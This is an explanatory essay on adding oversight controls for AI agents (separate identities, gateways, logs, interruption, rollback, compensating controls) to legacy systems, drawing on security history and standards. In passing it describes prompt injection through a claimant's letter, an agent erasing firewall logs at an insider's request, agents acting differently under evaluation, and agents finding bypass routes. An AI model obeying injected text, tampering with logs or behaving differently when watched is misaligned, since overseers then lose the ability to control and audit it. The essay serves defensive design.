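# Adding Safety Controls for AI to Systems That Cannot Support Them

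## What a safety control needs from the system it is added to

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *security control* as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects a system and the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information. A password check is a control, and so is a rule that two people must sign a large payment. A retrofit is the addition of a control to a system already in use. Engineers often retrofit controls, and much of the work is routine, but it isn't routine when the control relies on something the system lacks. For example, giving each employee a separate password does little on a machine that can store only one.

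The trouble is worst in legacy systems, which are older systems still in use that are hard to change, patch or replace. Age is only a rough guide. The British government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT* (2026) is based on burden and risk, and a system counts as legacy if it fails any one of seven criteria, such as supplier support or the number of staff who still know how to run it. Under an earlier definition, an estimated 28% of central government systems in Britain were legacy in 2024, according to Computer Weekly, and a parliamentary committee called them a major challenge to the use of AI in government. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty in factories and power plants, where old industrial controllers often lack error logging and password protection and may have no spare computing power to run them.

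An agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, for example by querying a database, changing a record or sending money. It often takes many actions in a row without a person choosing each one. Oversight is how people see, limit, stop and reverse what an agent does. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends live monitoring, interruption during a task, human approval of decisions, and auditing and reversal afterwards. Each of these requires something of the system the agent acts on.

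Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to pay claims. The agent would read each claim file, compare it with the policy, settle on an amount and enter the payment in a mainframe that the company has run for decades. The mainframe has one account, which every clerk and every program shares. It keeps no log of who did what, and it has no undo. Other software writes straight to its database, and payments go out in a single run each night. The mainframe's age is realistic. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), an audit for the US Congress, lists eleven critical federal systems between 23 and 60 years old.

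### A separate identity for the agent

People cannot oversee an agent if they cannot tell it apart from the system's other users. The Australian guide recommends that developers give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and that operators deny access to any agent missing from a trusted registry. Under the framework in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), identifiers must distinguish individual instances, not just types of agent, because two copies of the same model can work side by side and only one may have made a mistake.

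An older system typically has a shared account instead. This can be sensible, because many industrial systems run continuously, as Stouffer and colleagues note, and their operators stay logged on at all times. But a shared account cannot give the agent fewer rights than the staff, and nobody can revoke the agent's access without locking out the staff too. The insurer's agent needs permission to pay approved claims, but the shared account would also let it do anything else that a clerk or a program can do on the mainframe.

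Newer systems have a version of this problem too. A person may instruct one agent, which hands part of the job to another, which then calls a tool. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that existing access-control software reduces this chain to one member, usually the most recent caller, and so loses track of whose authority the action rests on. Standards are still unsettled. The NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

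### A point that every action passes through

A limit on what an agent may do needs a place in the system where it can be enforced. The security principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. For agents, this is usually done with a gateway, a component that every request between the agent and other systems must pass through. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central policy check on each request. They warn against checking permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can then exploit an approval that no longer holds.

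Older systems often allow direct database access. The rules about who may pay what are built into the screens that clerks use or covered in the clerks' training, so a program that writes directly to the database bypasses them. A gateway in front of the screens would not catch those writes. *Faramesh* (2026) also points out that traditional enterprise systems for money, code and identity records assume that authorization happens at a human pace. If a clerk at the insurer enters forty payments a day, a supervisor has time to notice an odd one, but an agent could enter thousands.

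Even a complete checkpoint will miss some harm if it judges each request alone. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and permission to send messages outside the company, and it can leak the file by doing both. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested whether remembering earlier steps helps, by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs against several rules for when to ask a person's approval. One rule became stricter about outgoing actions once the agent had read data. It flagged the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where that action could be identified, while a simpler rule that only separated reading from writing flagged 18. The stricter rule made nine more approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. This evidence is encouraging but narrow. All 11 additional catches came from treating a web request as a possible leak, and no agent ran with the rule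 in place, so nobody knows how the runs would have continued after a refusal.

### A reliable record

After a failure, investigators need to reconstruct what happened, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for logs of each agent's actions, its handoffs to other agents and its intermediate outputs. The agent must also be unable to alter these logs. In a scenario from the Australian guide, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. When a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

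Older equipment usually keeps only partial logs. Some industrial controllers cannot log privileged actions at all, and Stouffer and colleagues suggest having another machine, such as an engineer's workstation, record them instead. A business system may store the new balance and the time of the change but not who made it. Switching on a log would not be enough for the insurer, because every entry would name the same account and so would not show who took each action.

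Logging also depends on the checkpoint. In the design in *Auditable Agents* (2026), the component that intercepts an action before it runs also produces a signed, timestamped record of the action, the rule it applied and the outcome, whether or not the action goes ahead. A good gateway therefore provides most of a good log, though it captures the chain of delegation behind the immediate caller less well. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also observe that agents' long chains of reasoning produce huge, repetitive logs from which people struggle to extract anything useful.

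### A way to stop the agent mid-task

Tallam lists six ways to interrupt an agent other than switching it off: pausing it, escalating to a person, narrowing its permissions, modifying its action, deferring the action and rolling it back. Most of these require an underlying system that handles work one item at a time and can hold an item while somebody looks at it.

Many older business systems collect the day's transactions and process them in a batch overnight. Suppose the insurer's staff discover at four in the afternoon that the agent has been misreading a policy clause since morning. They can shut the agent down in a second, but its payments are already queued with the clerks' payments under the same account name, and the overnight run will send them. Cancelling the run would leave every other claimant unpaid. Plant operators face a harsher version of this problem, because they often cannot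 stop a control system without halting production, and they have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead.

An interruption can also leave work half done, for example with a claim marked as settled but not paid. Stopping safely then depends on being able to undo the steps already completed.

### A way to undo what the agent did

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring a system exactly to an earlier state. Somebody must have recorded that state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have the power to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can satisfy the first condition and still leave the action irreversible. The insurer's mainframe meets none of the three, and even a modern replacement would fail the third, because the claimant has the money by morning.

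Undoing an action takes preparation. A deleted database, for example, cannot be rebuilt from the deletion command alone. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, each tool saves whatever a reversal would need before it acts, and keeps a script that can restore the earlier state. *CoAgent* treats executed payments as impossible to reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) also classes completed financial settlements as irreversible, and distinguishes them from actions that a second action can offset, such as a mistaken notice that can be followed by a cancellation. Irreversible transactions are normal in older business systems, where an offset is often the best available remedy. After a wrong payment, for example, the original entry stays on the books, somebody posts a correcting entry, and the company asks for its money back.

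It is uncertain how much of an agent's work falls in this class. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes. The lowest is broadly for tools that only read, and the highest covers disclosures and other effects that no backup can undo. They put 203 tools above the lowest class, including 115 in the highest. These labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a higher class.

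Restoration can also erase other people's work. In the same researchers' experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file wiped out changes someone else had made since, and removing a table the agent had created also removed a row another user had added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. On a mainframe where clerks and agents write to the same records all day, such later changes would be routine.

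### Where the gap appears, and four responses to it

Business systems like the insurer's are the most familiar examples of systems that cannot supply what oversight needs. The research systems of AI laboratories, meaning the computing clusters, code stores and experiment tools that staff use to train and test models, can have the same problem. Engineers tend to build these research systems for speed and for colleagues they trust, so the problem seldom comes from age. An agent that works in them receives the same trust as those colleagues.

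Adding a control to the AI model itself is harder because developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so its internals have no obvious place to attach a check. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents' inner workings are often opaque, and warn that agents may behave differently while being evaluated. A gateway can control the requests that leave the model but not the reasoning that produced them. Tallam acknowledges this limit, explaining that the architecture constrains what an agent may do and leaves the model's behaviour to other methods.

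People disagree about what to do when the ideal control, the one that a standard or a sound design would call for, does not fit the system. Some hold that designers should build safety in from the start, because a control added to a design that never allowed for it will be weaker or more expensive. Others would install a compensating control, a different safeguard meant to reduce the same risk by a similar amount. Others would replace the old system first, because they see its design as technical debt that will keep creating extra work and risk for the owner until the system is replaced. The most cautious would have clerks continue to pay the claims and hold back the AI until the controls work.

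## The case for building safety in from the start

The argument for building safety in has been made longest in computer security. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Keeping these users apart was expensive because it meant buying separate machines for separate jobs, or running secret work at night and clearing the machine before morning. A panel of specialists studied whether existing systems could be shared securely, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that they could not. Unless a system was designed for security from the start, Anderson wrote, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit."

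Manufacturers had planned for accidents. Their controls could stop a faulty program from overwriting another program's data, but they had dismissed as unrealistic the idea that a customer would try to take over the machine. Anyone allowed to write and run programs on it could keep looking for a way around the controls until they found one.

### The reference monitor and the trouble with patching

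Anderson's remedy was a mechanism called the reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be drawn as a table, with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permitted actions in the cells.

Anderson set three conditions for the monitor. It must be tamperproof, since a user who can alter it can switch it off. It must always be invoked, and any program exempt from its checks becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it works in every case.

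Commercial systems failed to meet these seemingly obvious conditions. Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. It had a hardware register that resembled a reference monitor, confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call on the operating system to read a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor at those moments, then the monitor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too large to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

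Owners usually responded to such break-ins by fixing whatever the testers had found. Anderson thought this futile for a system with hostile users. A break-in reveals one flaw but may leave others undiscovered, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that the system is secure. Every known team had managed to break in. The owners of one large system spent 10 to 15 years of staff time making more than 250 changes after a break-in, but a second team then got in with less than a week's work.

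Anderson also put rough prices, in 1972 dollars, on the choices open to an owner.

| What the owner does | Cost to the owner | Cost of breaking in afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system alone | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Repairs the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrites selected parts | $1.5 to 2.5 million | $100,000 to 250,000 |
| Redesigns and rewrites it all | $10 million | "Blocked" |

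These are guesses, and the last entry is a forecast about a kind of system that nobody had yet built. Still, the row on repairs explains the panel's impatience, since half a million dollars of repairs would raise an attacker's costs by only $5,000. The row on selective rewriting shows that the panel did not reject all changes to existing systems. It wanted the Air Force to study whether the security-related parts of systems already in use could be rewritten, and it objected to fixing flaws without changing the structure that kept producing them. It also thought an existing machine could safely answer database queries from people with different clearances, if trusted staff wrote the software and the users could do nothing else on the machine.

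### Why an added check misses some requests

The "always invoked" condition is the hardest to meet in a retrofit. Saltzer and Schroeder turned it into the principle of complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, the check must apply during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and there must be a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

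An added control tends to cover normal operation, because that is the part its owner sees. The original designers also needed other routes through the system, and they had no reason to send those past a check that did not yet exist. IBM's OS/360 operating system, for example, had a well-known bypass for a repair tool nicknamed SUPERZAP. At the insurer, a gateway in front of the clerks' screens could miss the direct database writes, a restoration from backup, or a contractor's manual fix. Finding all these routes takes people who know the mainframe thoroughly, and the insurer may have few of them left.

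Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, that a system should refuse everything except what somebody has explicitly permitted, is also harder to apply to an old system. The principle is useful because a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and the person affected complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly without anyone noticing. A new system can start with an empty list of permissions, but a system that has run for decades has users and programs that depend on access nobody ever wrote down. Shutting everything off and restoring it piece by piece could stop the business, so operators may be tempted to leave access open and forbid the few things that look dangerous.

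A partial check can still be useful. Saltzer and Schroeder describe their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. The check's value depends largely on who might find the gap. A clerk who makes honest mistakes at a screen will probably never come across the repair tool, while a hostile programmer will go looking for it. An AI agent that tries one route after another to finish a task could find it without any hostile intent.

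### Multics

The Multics operating system is the best evidence for this view, and in one respect the most awkward. Its designers made security a main goal from 1965, when they planned it as a large shared service whose customers might have conflicting interests. The Air Force later considered using it for Pentagon staff with different clearances, and two Air Force officers first tried to break into it. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) reprint their 1974 evaluation and look back on it.

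The two officers worked on it part-time and set out to find one weakness in the hardware, one in the software and one in the operating procedures. They found all three and more. The penetration work took about 257 hours and $1,560 of computer time.

The most instructive flaw was in the Multics hardware, which was supposed to check every reference to stored information. A test program that ran for 1,100 hours over a year found no failing component, but it exposed an odd sequence of instructions that skipped the check. Honeywell indicated informally that the error came from a modification to the machine at MIT that the company later made to every other machine of that model. So the designers had built the check in, and a later change to something else broke it. Adding a safeguard can do the same kind of damage, and some added safeguards have caused accidents.

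Two people working part-time had therefore broken into a system designed for security, so built-in security is not enough on its own. In 1974, Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was not secure but could be improved. Its security functions were in identifiable places, so a review for weaknesses could be finished. In OS/360 or GCOS, those functions were scattered throughout the operating system, and the same review would be "literally endless". With added classification labels and a careful review, Multics could serve a benign setting in which every user held at least a Secret clearance. If hostile users might be present, they said, it would have to be restructured around a security kernel, a small core that does all the checking and can be proved correct.

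Honeywell made the improvements, and the enhanced Multics earned a high government security rating in 1985. The Air Force ended work on the kernel in August 1976, before it was finished. The version of Multics that people used was therefore a successful retrofit, and Karger and Schell say the original design made the retrofit possible.

Besides structure, they attribute its success to Honeywell's decision to ship the new controls to every Multics customer, which meant that anyone who wrote an application had to make it work with them. Other manufacturers sold similar controls as an option. Many application programmers did not know the option existed, and their programs did not work well with it.

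In 2002, Karger and Schell judged that most commercial systems were less secure than Multics had been in the early 1970s. Their clearest example is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data. Buffer overflows were among the most common ways for attackers to break into a computer in 2002, yet the published history of Multics security problems contains essentially none, partly because Multics programmers worked in PL/I, a language that makes the error hard to make.

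The 1972, 1974 and 2002 documents agree closely, but they are not independent. Schell, an Air Force officer, managed the programme behind Anderson's study. The 2002 paper also offers two security kernels as proof that the approach can work in practice, and Karger had co-written the account of one and Schell the account of the other. Karger and Schell concede that vendors would say customers would not pay for that level of assurance, and an approach that hardly anyone buys is a weak guide for most organizations even if it works.

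### Two internet retrofits that had to stay optional

Multics had one manufacturer, which could change the product for everybody. No one can do that for the internet, and two of its best-known retrofits show the result.

Mail servers have exchanged messages since 1982 using SMTP, a protocol that originally sent everything as readable text. In 1999 engineers standardized an extension called STARTTLS. The sending server connects without encryption, and the receiving server replies with a list of the features it supports. If STARTTLS is on the list, the sender sends a command to switch, and the two servers encrypt the rest of the conversation. Otherwise, the sender normally delivers the message unencrypted. The 2002 version of the standard forbade public mail servers from refusing unencrypted mail, because a server that refused it would have lost contact with every server that had not upgraded.

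That rule kept the mail flowing, but it also let attackers prevent encryption. The offer to encrypt is itself sent unencrypted, so anyone who controls part of the network in between can delete it, and the sender can't distinguish a deleted offer from an old server. When Durumeric and colleagues studied mail to and from Gmail in 2015, they found seven countries from which more than a fifth of incoming messages arrived unencrypted because of such interference. Later standards let a domain announce in advance that senders must encrypt, but these are optional too, and only a small minority of domains use them. Ordinary STARTTLS is now nearly universal among large providers, and according to Google's public figures for recent years, more than nine in ten messages between Gmail and other services are encrypted. Eavesdroppers therefore learn very little now, but an attacker who can interfere with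 the connection often still has a chance of reading the mail.

Internet routing had a similar problem. Tens of thousands of independent networks announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and for decades the neighbours accepted these announcements without checking them. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. The announcement spread, and for about two hours much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan.

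The retrofit is called the Resource Public Key Infrastructure, or RPKI. Whoever holds a block of addresses publishes a signed statement naming the network that may announce it. Other networks compare each announcement with these statements and can drop an announcement that contradicts one. If no statement exists, they have to let the announcement through, because in the early years a stricter rule would have cut them off from most of the internet. Protection therefore requires the holder to sign and the networks along the way to check, though they may never deal with each other. Even then, RPKI confirms only the origin of a route, so a network can still falsely claim to lie on the path to the rightful one.

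The core standards date from 2012. By May 2024, according to NIST's public monitor, signed statements covered just over half of the routes for the older and more common type of internet address. Adoption has been slow, but the total understates the benefit because many of the largest carriers now drop route announcements that contradict these statements, which also protects the smaller networks behind them.

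Perhaps the original designers of email should have required encryption and signatures, but computers in 1982 were slow at cryptography, and a mail system that required it might have lost to one that did not. People who argue for building safety in from the start rarely count the systems that never spread because their security made them too awkward to adopt.

### Safe AI, or AI made safe

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2024), in *AI*, applies the argument to AI models themselves. He calls the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap because it suggests that AI systems turn up like an alien spaceship and somebody else then has to make them harmless. He argues that developers should instead make safe AI, so that safety follows from how they built the system. Russell wants AI to become a field in which engineers can analyse the whole structure of a system, as they can with an aircraft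 or a nuclear power plant.

Russell suggests several ways to build safety in from the start. Developers could assemble systems from parts they understand. They could restrict an AI to choosing the next valid step in a mathematical proof, so that it can derive only what follows from the premises people gave it. Or they could design a machine to serve human interests while leaving it uncertain about what those interests are. Russell says that, under certain assumptions, such a machine would defer to people and let them switch it off.

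Russell's argument is a new form of Anderson's complaint about break-in teams. A test can show that a model misbehaves but cannot establish that it never will, so Russell would require developers to prove in advance that a system will not cross certain lines, such as copying itself without permission. Russell also says that a properly built system would need no testing, which goes further than the comparison supports, since aircraft makers understand their designs very well and still test them for years.

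A bigger weakness is that the alternative is not available. Russell admitted in the talk that nobody could yet replace ChatGPT with a product that is safe by construction, and he described early progress in Minecraft. Today's leading models are still trained networks of the kind he criticizes. His argument is aimed at the developers who choose how to build AI, and it is little help to an insurer that has to choose from what is on sale.

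A narrower argument from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is more useful to that insurer because it identifies something specific that was never built in. In December 2025, David C pointed out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models do not separate instructions from data. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it marks one passage as an order and another as material to examine. When the insurer's agent handles a claim, the model receives the company's instructions and the claimant's letter as a single stream of text, so a sentence in the letter can influence the model as though the company had written it. Security specialists call this weakness prompt injection.

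Databases once had a problem that looks the same. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. The fix was to send the database the command and the visitor's text separately, which worked because a database engine treats commands and data as different things. Even so, it took about a decade of breaches before the flaw became rare. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent distinction for a fix to rely on. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions, or they can mark outside text as data. Both methods reduce the risk, but neither creates a boundary between instructions and data.

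The resulting advice is to manage the weakness with ordinary software rules that limit what the system can do and do not depend on the model's output being right. For example, while a model is processing text from a stranger, it could have only the privileges that the stranger would have. Some risk will remain, and David C says that if an organization cannot tolerate it, the job may be a poor use for a language model. This is a judgement about current models, not a proof about all possible ones. David C writes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. Somebody might yet design a model with a separate channel for instructions, but that would be building safety in, which only a developer could do.

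Agent software often makes matters worse. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source programs that let a language model use a person's files, email and other accounts. The best known, OpenClaw, had accumulated more than 100 published vulnerabilities in about half a year. All four programs, including IronClaw, whose makers had put security first, fed trusted and untrusted text into the same context. They also enforced file permissions and processed incoming text at the same privilege level. A conventional operating system would separate these functions so that an error in handling input could not also disable the file checks.

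Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system, with the language model as the untrusted user. This comparison suggests a partial answer to Russell. Anderson assumed that some users' programs would be hostile, so the reference monitor controlled what programs could reach. An organization can do the same with a model it cannot inspect, provided somebody designs the software around the model to enforce those limits. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established operating-system techniques would address many of the weaknesses they found, but that some of the agents' abilities remain insecure by design.

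The insurer would soon reach the limit of this protection, because its agent must have permission to pay claims. If a claimant's letter steers the model into approving a bad claim, even a perfect reference monitor would allow the payment, since the agent is authorized to make it.

### Retrofits that worked

Windows was not a lost cause, which suggests that Anderson was only partly right. After a run of damaging worms, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff in January 2002 to put security ahead of new features. The company paused work on Windows for about two months to train its developers and review existing code. In 2004 it made a set of security steps compulsory in the design and testing of its products. The same year it released a free update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default, including on existing machines. Steven Lipner, who had served on Anderson's panel as a young researcher,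 helped run the programme.

Microsoft counted fewer than half as many serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 as for Windows 2000 over a comparable period. Bulletins cover only the flaws that people have found and Microsoft has acknowledged, so this is evidence of improvement but not of security in Anderson's sense. Windows never had a core small enough to verify, and Microsoft still issues fixes every month. But hundreds of millions of people were using Windows, and a large improvement to it helped them more than a verified system they would never run.

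Google's Android provides better numbers. Much of Android is written in C and C++, which make it easy to introduce buffer overflows and other memory errors. Around 2019 Google began moving new development to languages that prevent most of these errors, including Rust. According to Arghire in SecurityWeek, Google concentrated on getting the new code to work alongside the old. Help Net Security's *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled, and here’s why* emphasizes that Google did not rewrite the old code.

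Google (2024) reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in six years. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 within about five years (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not shrink merely because other kinds of flaw became more common. In 2025 the share dropped below 20% for the first time, Vander Stoep (2025) reported for Google in *Rust in Android*.

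Leaving the old code alone worked well because most vulnerabilities are in recent code. Engineers find and fix flaws over the years, so code that nobody otherwise changes gradually becomes safer. "Code matures and gets safer with time," Google wrote in a post that Cybersecurity Dive quotes. Once programmers were adding fewer new memory errors, the total fell as engineers fixed the existing ones.

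Vander Stoep also compares the two kinds of code directly. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million in the company's C and C++. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage, because the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to search it. But even if it contained fifty more such flaws, the density would be only about a hundredth of the C and C++ figure. The change did not slow the work down either. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and engineers had to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often.

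The single Rust flaw supports the argument for added controls, because a separate layer of protection caught an error that the safer language had let through. The flaw was a buffer overflow, and it would have been harmless in practice on most devices because Android's memory allocator places protected gaps around large blocks of data. The gaps stop a program that runs past the end of a block and make it crash visibly.

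Android built safety in partway through the system's life by switching to Rust for new code. A compiler has to translate code into machine instructions before it can run, and the Rust compiler rejects most memory errors at that stage. The check has therefore applied to all of that code since the switch. This worked because a single company decides what goes into Android and its engineers write so much new code. Microsoft was in a similar position with Windows. No single company controls mail or routing, so their retrofits had to work with systems that had not yet adopted them.

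Copying Google would help the insurer little, because its staff add so little new code to the mainframe that a rule for new code would take decades to make a difference. Bugs also become rarer as people find them, but the insurer's main problem is a shared account, which will not go away with time and will weaken every log and limit the company adds. This suggests that designers should prioritize the few features that other controls depend on, above all separate identities and a checkpoint that nothing can bypass. They can leave much of the rest for later, as Honeywell did with its labels.

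Building safety in from the start matters even more for the parts of a system that a later owner cannot change. With enough time and money, the insurer could give its agent a separate account and close the side routes into its database, but it cannot make a rented language model distinguish the company's instructions from a claimant's letter.

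## The case for compensating controls

The insurer cannot quickly redesign its mainframe, and it did not build the language model it rents, but it can put a safeguard somewhere else. If the mainframe cannot limit what an agent pays out, a machine in front of it might. Supporters of compensating controls regard this as ordinary engineering. They judge a safeguard by how much risk it removes, and one in an unusual place may remove as much as the one a textbook would recommend.

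An owner who wants to avoid an expensive control can make the same argument for a cheap substitute that doesn't work. An industry that allows substitutes therefore needs a way to tell which ones work, and the payment card industry has the most explicit test.

### The payment card test

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) sets security rules for organizations that store, process or transmit card details. Card companies and banks enforce the rules through their contracts with merchants. Many of the rules are specific. For example, every user must have a unique ID so that investigators can trace each action to one person. A hotel whose old booking system supports only one login cannot comply with this rule.

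The hotel may propose a compensating control only if a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting the requirement as written. Lauren Holloway, a director at the PCI Security Standards Council, said in *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* (2022) that organizations often use compensating controls for a legacy system or process that they cannot update. In slides on version 4.0 of the standard, the council ruled out business convenience and poor planning as justifications.

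An organization that passes the threshold must then show that its substitute satisfies five conditions:

- It meets the intent and rigour of the original requirement.
- It provides a similar level of defence against the risk that the requirement addresses.
- It goes "above and beyond" the other requirements of the standard.
- It addresses the additional risk of not meeting the requirement. (Earlier versions asked for a control "commensurate with" that risk.)
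- It works now and will keep working. A new control cannot make up for a task that somebody failed to do two quarters ago.

The "above and beyond" condition stops organizations from counting the same safeguard twice. If administrators' passwords cross the network unencrypted, the hotel cannot offer long passwords and account lockouts as compensation, because the standard already requires both for that system. They would not help anyway, since an eavesdropper can read a long password as easily as a short one. The hotel may, however, use a safeguard that the standard requires only for some other part of its business, and it may combine several. For instance, if a supplier has not yet issued a security update, the hotel could isolate the vulnerable machine on its own part of the network, allow connections only from the few devices that need it, and inspect all traffic that reaches it.

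In *Are operating systems that are no longer supported by the vendor non-compliant* (2013), the council suggested protecting operating systems that no longer receive updates with controls such as monitoring, isolation and a rule that only approved programs may run. It warned that these examples alone would not be enough, and that the owner might also have to review newly discovered attacks regularly and adjust the defences to each. The council described the arrangement as temporary and expected the owner to have an active plan to upgrade.

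For each requirement it cannot meet, the organization completes a worksheet with six headings, which cover the constraint, the substitute, the objectives of the original control and the substitute, any additional risk, how the organization tested the substitute, and how it will maintain it. An assessor must examine every substitute thoroughly at each annual assessment. In June 2026 guidance, the PCI Security Standards Council said that the paperwork should make sense without unwritten background knowledge, because an assessor may otherwise be unable to confirm that the control works.

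The council does not approve substitutes itself, because its staff are not on site and cannot see the other safeguards around a control (PCI Security Standards Council, 2012). A trained assessor decides instead. An assessor who helped to design or build a control may not assess it. The 2024 standard states this rule for a separate option called the customized approach, and the June 2026 guidance also applies it to compensating controls. The rule is sensible, since people who design a control tend to test it against the failures they have already thought of. But its protection is incomplete, because the organization normally chooses and pays its assessor, and many smaller merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire.

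A compensating control is for an organization that *cannot* meet a requirement as written. The customized approach, often confused with it, is for an organization that could meet the requirement but *chooses* to reach the same objective in another way, perhaps with newer technology. That organization doesn't have to justify its choice, but it has to do more work. It must analyse the risk, test its own design and keep evidence that the design works, and the assessor must then devise separate tests. The council recommends the customized approach only for organizations with dedicated risk staff, and it bars merchants that assess themselves from using it. An organization may use both options for the same requirement on different machines, but it cannot use a compensating control to make up for a customized design that falls short.

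These rules work well for exposing weak excuses but less well for measuring substitutes. The standard has no scale for a "similar level of defence", so two competent assessors could disagree about the hotel's arrangements and have no number to settle it.

### Substitutes in factories and power plants

Industrial engineers have to use substitute controls more often, because their equipment lasts for decades and they can rarely stop it for long. Stouffer and colleagues set a similar test in their guide for NIST. When a plant's equipment cannot support a required control, or the control would endanger safety or reliability, the owner should give a "complete and convincing rationale" for why the substitute offers equivalent protection. Compensating controls, they write, "are not exceptions or waivers". A compensating control is supposed to provide the missing protection by other means, not let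 the owner operate without it.

Some controllers that open and close valves cannot check a password, so they accept any command that reaches them. A plant can put such a controller on a separate network, with firewalls that allow traffic only between neighbouring levels of the plant's network. A computer in the accounts office then cannot send a command directly to the controller. For stronger separation, the plant can install a one-way gateway. These gateways often send data as light, with only a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so readings can leave the plant but no command can travel back.

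Passive monitoring can supply some of the missing records. A device copies network traffic without sending anything to the controller, so it can't slow or crash it. Industrial traffic is repetitive, which makes an unusual command easier to spot than on an office network. Encryption, itself a useful control, can hide such commands from the monitor. Stouffer and colleagues advise caution with equipment that blocks suspicious traffic automatically, since a mistaken block could disrupt the plant. They suggest placing it further from the machinery.

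Some substitutes are simpler, such as locking the controller in a cabinet. Many controllers have a physical key switch, and Stouffer and colleagues recommend leaving the key in the "Run" position except while somebody is reprogramming the controller. If nobody can update a machine, a plant can fit a small security device in the cable that leads to it. If no automatic mechanism will work, staff can follow a written procedure instead.

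IEC 62443, the main international family of standards for industrial security, follows the same logic. Engineers group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control the connections between them, called conduits. If a component lacks a required capability, a "compensating countermeasure" elsewhere in the system can provide it. In an example close to the insurer's problem, a control system cannot identify its operators individually, so guards and gates restrict the control room to known staff. This keeps strangers out, but after an accident it would show only that someone in the room had entered the command.

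The IEC standards also grade protection by the kind of threat it should withstand, from accidental misuse at level 1 to skilled, determined and well-funded attackers at level 4. This makes "a similar level of defence" more specific than it is in PCI DSS. For example, a locked cabinet may adequately replace a password when the threat is a careless visitor, but do so poorly when it is a saboteur on the staff.

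Physical barriers are poor controls for AI agents, because the insurer would deliberately give the agent access to the mainframe. Keeping strangers out of the machine room would not stop the agent from making a wrong payment. Network separation has a related weakness. Stouffer and colleagues note that a barrier between zones does not stop an intruder from moving within one.

### Where a substitute acts

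It helps to sort substitutes by the point at which they act, because that determines which harms they can prevent.

| Where it acts | In a factory | For an AI agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the system | Separate network, one-way link, locked cabinet | Network rule that the agent may connect only to a gateway | Harm by anyone with legitimate access |
| Before the action | In-line device that blocks dangerous commands | Limits on the type and size of each transaction | Harmful actions within the limits |
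| After the action | Passive monitoring | Log review, alerts | Harm that happens before anyone responds |
| Through a person | Operator who must turn a key | Clerk who approves each payment | Errors that a busy person overlooks |

The choice of control depends largely on whether somebody can undo the action. If an agent adds a mistaken note to a claim file, a weekly review of the log may be enough, because a clerk can correct the note. A payment needs a check before the money leaves, or a delay that gives a later check time to work. In old systems that lack a way to stop or undo an action, a delay can replace both features, because staff can stop a payment while it is waiting and then have nothing to undo.

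Controls that act through a person seem easiest to add, because almost any system can have someone check requests against a list. But they depend on that person's attention, which tends to fade when nearly every request is harmless.

### Gateways and sidecars for AI agents

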